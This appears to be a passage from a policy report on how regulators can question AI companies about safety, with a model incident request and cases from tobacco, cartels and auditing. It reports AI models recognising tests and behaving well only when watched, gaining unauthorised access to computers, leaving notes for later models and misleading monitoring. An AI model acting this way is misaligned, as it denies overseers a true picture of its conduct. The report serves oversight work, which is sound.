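Test results are harder to judge. The FDA held a complete list of antidepressant trials, but nobody holds one of an AI company's tests, so researchers can count only what companies have published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. Some of the fall comes from new criteria and companies added to the index. In 2024 companies had to submit reports to be scored, but in 2025 the researchers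 collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. The scores also cover much besides safety, such as training data and energy use, so a more useful finding here is that companies usually publish risk evaluations but give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

Companies can also choose which version of a model to report on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, criticises publishing results only for models with safeguards switched on. These results may understate how dangerous the model would be once somebody got round the safeguards. The cigarette test had the same flaw, because the machine left open the filter holes that smokers' fingers covered.

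Outside testers could correct these omissions if they were free to publish. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that none of twelve developers had committed to letting outside evaluators write independent reports without suppression. The lack of this commitment doesn't prove that any company has blocked a report. Anthropic scored highest on openness about evaluation results, at 77%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%.

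AI companies sometimes publish promised reports late or not at all. In 2023 Google promised to publish reports for all significant new public models, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025) cites Google's failure to do so as proof that voluntary openness is unstable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, and might have broken SB 53, California's AI safety law (Forlini 2026).

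Missing safety information is not always a sign of concealment. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, short documents that describe a model, on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's design and performance, but safety information was often missing. Many people who post models there have no regulator to fear, so the omissions are more likely due to lack of effort than to strategy. *Position* (2026) examined the public documents of 14 popular image and video generators. Only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material, and Midjourney and several others had no public card. *Position* notes that a missing document does not mean the company has no safeguards.

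Some evidence points the other way. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report explaining why. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of far more embarrassing incidents.

### Secrecy, pledges and preparation for tests

When reviewers asked Roche for its Tamiflu trials, it offered data only under a confidentiality agreement. AI companies have a better reason for secrecy, since published details can help attackers. Governments accept this reasoning. Yew and Judge point out that Britain's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish its test results or disclose whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

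SB 53 should make the prediction easy to check. It lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. So far, the main public dispute, over ChatGPT logs, has been about users' privacy instead. During that dispute, in November 2025, OpenAI said it planned to let users encrypt their conversations with ChatGPT. Yew and Judge had already described how encryption can keep a company from having to turn over messages under subpoena, since it can't hand over what it can't read. Encryption would also protect users' conversations from hackers and from OpenAI.

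Like the cigarette makers' advertising code of 1964, the White House accord came when binding action was near. But binding steps were so frequent in 2026 that most dates would have fitted the prediction. Between 1 August and 31 October, the EU's enforcement powers took effect, and American and European officials issued demands or began investigations on at least six other dates. On about two-thirds of the days in that period, another such step was at most two weeks away. A fair test would need a long period with few such steps for comparison.

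Cigarette makers designed filters that did well on the FTC's smoking machine. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model, tuned for conversation, to a popular public ranking of chatbots, where it came second. Meta did not release that version to the public, and the version it did release ranked far lower. Meta said that it experiments with many custom versions. The episode shows that a company will prepare for a test that affects its reputation, but because the ranking was commercial, it does not show that the company has done the same for a safety test.

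Investigators can repeat an AI test thousands of times in a day, an advantage the FTC lacked with cigarettes, which took decades to make people ill. They also face two new problems, because a company can change a model after the test and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Bommasani and colleagues report growing evidence that models often can. If a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, the tests will show a rate of 0.2%. Running more of them will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2%.

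If a company trains a model on examples that resemble the tests, the model may learn to behave well in situations that look like tests, even if no employee planned it. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, because none of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

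## How to write requests that are hard to game

A regulator can demand information that AI companies don't volunteer, such as how much a model's training data overlapped with its tests, but how much it learns depends partly on how it writes the request. Many of the tactics in the older cases worked because the request left the company a choice, and a better request can remove some of those choices. No agency has tested a full set of rules for writing such requests against the usual practice. Support for these rules comes from individual investigations, some theory and one unusually good experiment.

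### Ask about systems first and describe events by what happened

A company that decides where to search can avoid the places it doesn't want searched. An agency should therefore first ask which systems hold relevant records, how long each one keeps them, and what indexes or logs exist. It can then use those indexes and logs to choose what to request, as Minnesota's lawyers did with the cigarette makers' indexes.

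Investigators should ask how a company's systems work, because the company can answer a question about policy with a policy document, as Google did when the Justice Department asked about retention. A better question would have been what happens to a message in each system after a day, a month and a year if nobody changes the settings.

Companies can also dispute what the words in a request mean. Walburn recalls that the cigarette makers' lawyers told Minnesota they did not understand "addictive target levels of nicotine". The state could instead have asked for any document discussing how much nicotine keeps a smoker smoking. If a request describes what happened or what a document is about, the company can't avoid it by using a different name.

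Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI is only partly hard to game. The Alabama Attorney General defined the July 2026 intrusion by citing two online reports as they stood on particular dates, so later edits to the reports could not change the definition. It also includes any other event that month in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a computer or account. But another request covers cases in which a model "left notes apparently for future versions of itself", a phrase from a Reuters article. A lawyer could argue that instructions left for a different model don't count. It would be safer to ask for any text that a model wrote, without being told to, to influence its own or another model's later behaviour.

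Broad definitions also cover trivial events, such as a single failed login. An agency can therefore ask for a count of all the events covered and for documents about only a small share of them.

### Fix the population, then draw the sample

A company can make a search or a failure rate look better by deciding afterwards which records to count. The agency should get a complete count of the records and the company's decision on each one before choosing which to check. Otherwise the company can correct only the records it knows the agency will see, as the cigarette makers did with their privilege claims.

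An agency can detect later tampering by asking for a list of file fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents and that changes if the file does. Alabama asked OpenAI for the hash of each document it hands over. If an agency also asked for hashes of the documents a company sets aside, it could confirm that nobody had changed or removed them before it drew its sample.

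Suppose the custodians hold 1,000,000 documents, and the company hands over 100,000 of them. The agency draws 1,500 at random from the other 900,000 and finds that 30 (2%) are relevant. The search therefore missed about 18,000 relevant documents. If everything the company handed over was relevant, the search's recall was 100,000 out of 118,000, or about 85%. Because the sample is small, the true recall could plausibly be from 80% to 89%. At a minute per document, reviewing the sample takes 25 hours.

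Padding would distort this result. If only 40,000 of the delivered documents were relevant, recall would be 40,000 out of 58,000, or 69%. The agency therefore needs to sample the delivered documents too. Its own staff should judge relevance in both samples, since the company's lawyers may have read the request too narrowly.

This method measures how thorough a search was, but it is very unlikely to find a smoking gun. Suppose the company has hidden only ten decisive documents among the 900,000. The chance that a sample of 1,500 includes at least one is

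1 − (1 − 1,500/900,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

The agency would have to read about 233,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten important ones. But if it knows that the ten are among 5,000 messages sent by a few people, a random sample of 1,500 would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Reading all 5,000 would take about 83 hours and find all ten, provided the reader recognised their importance.

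An agency should test the whole search with random samples and ask for small, complete sets of messages around particular events. To choose those sets well, it needs to know who worked on what, which it can learn from organisation charts, indexes and witnesses.

### What to check when little can be checked

Some claims take weeks to verify, so an agency can check only a few. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a listener who must accept or reject a request whose merit depends on two facts. The speaker knows both facts and always wants the request accepted, but the listener can check only one. In one of the paper's examples, an employer has time to interview only one of an applicant's two former bosses.

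An employer who wants someone who did well in both jobs should ask for an account of both, then pick at random which boss to check with. If the applicant chooses the boss, anyone who did well in at least one job will pass. With the random check, an applicant who did badly in one job and lies about it will fail half the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can eliminate errors. For three applicants, one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second, the probabilities of a wrong decision add up to at least 1 under any rule. The random check reaches this minimum, with probabilities of 0, ½ and ½.

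A different rule works better when a good result can make up for a bad one. Suppose each job has a score, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants a total of at least 1. If the employer checks one job at random, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. If the applicant chooses which job the employer checks, and is hired only if its score is at least two-thirds, the error rate falls to a sixth, the lowest possible under any rule.

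Safety is usually closer to the case in which both jobs must be done well, because careful testing before release does not make up for failing to monitor a model afterwards. An investigator with little time should therefore get the company's full written account of its testing and monitoring, and then choose at random which to examine.

In the model, a company that lies loses only the request. A real agency can also fine a company for a false answer, which makes the random check more effective. In the withholding formula, checking one of two areas at random makes q one half, so a company gains from hiding a problem only if L is greater than S. If the company can predict which area the agency will check, q is zero in the other area, and no penalty is large enough to deter hiding a problem there.

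Asking several parties the same question can take less work than checking one party's answer. After an AI agent breaks into a computer, the developer, the contractor that built the test, the cloud provider that hosted it and the computer's owner may each have records. If three of them each have a 50% chance of disclosing the break-in, independently of one another, the agency has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of learning of it. The chances are less independent if the parties share lawyers or a contract forbids one of them to talk. Sending everyone the same question on the same day gives them less time to agree on an answer.

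The EU has opened one such source. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to regulators if they think the developer has broken the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). In an open letter described by Uuk, three campaign groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. Cloud providers' bills could help verify the claims about computing power.

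Tests need to be secret because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials testing a model require its developer to switch off any logging that would record their access, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. They can also demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights.

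The content of the test can therefore stay secret, but the developer will know a test is coming, because the Commission has to issue a decision that specifies the access it wants and a deadline. Surprise has helped in factory inspections, and AI testers could get a similar effect by also running their tests through ordinary paid accounts. If a model behaved worse there than in the official evaluation, the developer would have to explain the difference.

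Logs can also reveal that someone has stolen an official's password, so switching them off is risky. An independent organisation could instead keep them sealed until the evaluation was over.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Agencies often rely on private auditors, whom the audited companies usually choose and pay. The White House accord allows the same arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

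Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. An auditor caught cheating could lose its certification, but plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors, for about 24,000 rupees on average. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

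- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

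Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, and many of the false readings were just inside the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Their plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The new rules added about 21,000 rupees (roughly $400) to the cost of each audit.

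Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with higher pay but no back-checks could still take a bribe, and an auditor who faces back-checks but needs the plant to rehire it still gains from a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and about 30% of the plants in each group filed no report in a typical year.

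The lesson may carry over only partly to AI. Honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's safety controls are adequate, even if they would get similar readings from the same chimney. Back-checks would work best on results that someone else can reproduce, such as a test of a fixed version of a model. It may also be hard to find enough qualified auditors who don't already work for an AI company. The European Commission appoints the outside experts for its own evaluations, and developers can object to an expert but can't choose one. The Commission has to consider any contracts the experts have had with developers over at least the previous twelve months.

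### Certificates and silence

When dozens of lawyers and engineers work on a response to a request, each can assume somebody else checked the answer. A certificate signed by a named officer makes one person responsible. Alabama's form also requires the names of everyone who helped prepare the answer, which gives investigators a list of possible witnesses.

The form also asks too much of the person signing, who must swear to a "diligent, complete, and comprehensive search" for everything requested. A good search of a million documents may find 85% of the relevant ones, so nobody can be sure that theirs was complete. People who have to sign a statement like this will probably come to treat it as a formality. A more useful certificate would list the systems the company searched, the people the signer asked, the estimated recall and any gaps the signer knows about. A company would then find it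 harder to choose a signer who knows nothing, because that signer's list would be short.

Silence needs similar treatment. In Dye's model, firms can hide bad results because outsiders can't tell them from firms with no results. A request can remove much of that cover by making the company choose one of four answers to each question:

- it has the records and encloses them
- it has them and withholds them, on a stated ground
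- it looked and found none
- it has not looked

A company that stopped a study after a worrying result would then have to lie to hide that it had run the study.

The agency should also state beforehand what it will do if a company leaves a question unanswered. In anti-dumping cases, which concern imports sold at unfairly low prices, US law lets the Commerce Department make adverse assumptions about a company that doesn't cooperate to the best of its ability. Most investigators have less freedom. Even when a company doesn't answer, the European Commission has to prove a competition offence, and it can't force the company to admit one. An agency in that position can warn that it will inspect the company or impose a daily penalty. It should ask what happened and leave the question of guilt for later.

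The new EU rules for AI cases add another deterrent to misleading officials. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

### Rewards for coming forward

Investigators learn more when somebody has a reason to talk before being asked. Competition authorities use leniency programmes to create that reason in cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree on matters such as prices. The first member to confess can escape punishment while the others face fines and, in the United States, prison, so every member has to worry that another will confess first.

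Leniency programmes are hard to evaluate because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never found. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined the pattern of discoveries in twenty years of US cases, during which the US introduced a more generous leniency policy in 1993. If leniency helps authorities catch cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level. Miller's tests supported both effects. Steffen Brenner, however, found no evidence that the European Commission's first programme, which began in 1996, made collusion harder. The Commission made its terms more generous in 2002.

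Companies can also game leniency. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) presents a theoretical model in which firms may form a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and confess to it, to reduce the risk of conviction in a more valuable one. An AI company could similarly report a series of harmless incidents to look candid. Leniency should apply only to what a company reports, and a company that has knowingly hidden something worse should lose it.

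An AI company that hides its own incident has no co-conspirators who might report it, but contractors, outside evaluators and employees may know about it. For example, the outside partner that mistakenly connected Anthropic's models to the internet could have reported the error itself. If only the first to come forward received the full reward, companies and their contractors would compete to report.

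The withholding formula gives the size of discount that a company needs. Let r be the share of the liability that the agency forgives if a company reports itself. The company then pays (1 − r)L, compared with an average of q(L + S) if it conceals the problem. Reporting is cheaper when

r > 1 − q(L + S)/L.

Suppose a company faces a $500 million fine for an offence, an extra $500 million penalty for concealing it, and a 20% chance of being caught if it stays silent. The discount for reporting the offence has to exceed 60% for reporting to lower the company's expected penalty. Without the extra penalty for concealment, it would have to exceed 80%. Discounts this large make the original offence cheaper, which could encourage more offences. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits this problem by forgiving only the punitive part of a fine when a company finds, promptly reports and fixes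 its own violation. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule.

Whistleblower payments give individuals a reason to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays people 10% to 30% of the money it collects with their help in cases with penalties above $1 million. In the first section's example, twenty colleagues could report the hidden memo. If a reward raised each one's chance of doing so from 2% to 5%, the chance that at least one would report it would rise from 33% to 64%, and the penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from about $1 billion to $280 million.

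Payments based on fines work only if the fines are large. California's AI safety law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, which may be less than an employee would lose if the company's shares fell. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and 10% of that would be €60 million. But the EU's whistleblower tool offers anonymity rather than money. People with a professional connection to a developer can report violations in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Anonymity may matter more than money to someone who wants to keep working in a small industry. Large rewards may also lead people to delay reporting until the harm, and therefore the fine, has grown.

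### A model request about safety incidents

The request below assumes that an agency has the legal power to demand documents and written answers from a frontier AI company. It defines an event as any occasion since 1 January 2026 on which one of the company's models did one of these things during training, testing or use:

- entered or tried to enter a computer, account or database without its owner's permission
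- used a credential that nobody had given it
- acted to avoid or mislead monitoring

The definition applies whatever the company calls the event and whether or not the attempt succeeded.

| What the company must do | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Within 7 days, list every system that records what your models do or what staff write about it. Give its deletion settings and stop deletion of records about events. | Shows where to look, and whether records are disappearing |
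| Within 14 days, state how many training runs, test runs and agent sessions took place each month, and what share you monitored. | Fixes the population and shows where nobody was watching |
| Within 30 days, list every event. State when it happened, when a person or program first noticed it, when a manager learned of it and when you told anyone outside. | Separates slow discovery from slow reporting |
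| For each event, state whether the model reached an outside system and whether a tester was trying to provoke it. | Separates real intrusions from laboratory exercises |
| Describe how you searched for events. We will then choose 1,500 of the records in which you found none. | Lets the agency estimate recall |
| For ten events that we will choose, hand over all messages, tickets and draft reports by the people who handled them, from two weeks before the event until two weeks after its discovery. | Produces a small, complete set of records that employees wrote at the time |
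| Name the contractors, evaluators, cloud providers and victims connected with each event. | Allows the agency to ask them the same questions |
| List every study of such behaviour that you began, including those you stopped, with your reasons for stopping. | Prevents a company from hiding a bad result by abandoning the study |
| For each document you withhold, give its author, recipients, purpose and the legal ground. You must still state the facts in the list of events. | Keeps privilege from covering facts |
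| For each question, state whether you enclose records, withhold them, found none or did not look. We will treat a missing answer as a refusal and seek an order or an inspection. | Settles in advance how the agency will read silence |
| Have a named senior officer certify the systems searched, the people asked, the estimated recall and any known gaps. You may correct honest errors within 14 days without penalty. | Makes one person responsible and encourages corrections |
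| Send the attached notice to everyone who has worked on testing, telling them how to contact us in confidence. | Reaches witnesses without making the company name them |

The agency should draw most of the 1,500 records from sessions with internet access, where a model is more likely to break into an outside computer, and adjust its estimate to account for the uneven sampling.

The EU sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of the riskiest models received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. These safety questions concerned the companies' practices. Sending similar questions to many companies lets officials compare the answers, but companies can describe good practices at length without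 revealing whether anyone followed them. According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply risks a fine for silence only after it receives another request, so it can gain time by ignoring the first.

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which is closer to the model request. The answers will be of little use unless the question also defined an incident. The AI Office still prefers to begin with voluntary talks, which the Commission calls a first tool of choice. Officials can learn a company's vocabulary from these talks before they write binding questions, but the company also learns what interests them.

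Alabama's subpoena goes to the other extreme. It asks for all documents about the July intrusion, every draft of each document, and the search terms OpenAI used to find them. These details would help an investigator reconstruct the search. But the state asked for everything at once, without first finding out where OpenAI keeps its records or how many tests it runs, and several requests have no start date. The instructions also conflict, since one requires OpenAI to black out privileged passages and hand over the rest, while another forbids masking any part of a document. A contradiction like this gives a company an easy reason to ask for clarification instead of searching.

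### Burden, secrets, privacy and fishing

Answering a large request can cost a company millions of dollars even if it has done nothing wrong. The model request limits this cost by requiring counts and lists for everything but full records for only ten events. Alabama asked for "all documents" about the intrusion but only for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the damage. The second wording reduces the work because a company can stop once it has answered the question. A small developer may not keep the logs that the model request assumes, so an agency should send it only to large developers. A smaller request also gives the agency less to read.

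Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, since model weights or details of a security flaw could be very valuable to a thief. The EU's rules require outside experts to protect what they learn and to have adequate security. If a company wants to see the Commission's evidence against it, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted file. These rules protect better against deliberate disclosure than against hacking. It would be safer for officials to inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's own computers than to take a copy.

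Users' conversations raise a stronger objection because the users have done nothing to attract an investigation. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, so an agency can learn a great deal from test records that contain no customer conversations. If it needs real conversations, it can ask for a random sample with names removed and read it in a secure room, as the Commission did with Facebook's sensitive documents. Even this would not protect users completely.

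Lawyers call a request made to look for wrongdoing, without any particular suspicion, a fishing expedition. American agencies have considerable freedom to make such requests. In *Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. European courts are stricter about the Commission's inspections, which need reasonable grounds for suspicion. Asking in stages answers part of the objection to fishing expeditions, because the agency chooses the ten events from the company's own list and can give a reason for each. The random sample is harder to defend, since most of its records will be irrelevant. Its purpose is to check the search, and an agency should promise not to use it for anything else unless it reveals serious harm.

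### Does asking discourage companies from looking?

A demand like Alabama's, for the names of all employees who have ever raised a safety concern, could discourage employees from raising one, because the company would have to compile a list of those who had. The notice in the model request lets employees decide whether to come forward. It will probably reach fewer witnesses than a list would, and an agency that already suspects a cover-up may reasonably decide it needs the names.

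Asking for abandoned studies creates a similar problem, because a company may cancel optional research if it expects opponents to see a bad result. To reduce this risk, an agency could promise not to seek a higher penalty because of a study that the company recorded and acted on promptly. But the agency can't make that promise on behalf of customers or investors, who may obtain the same study in a lawsuit. A company that fears them more than the regulator would still have a reason not to begin the research.
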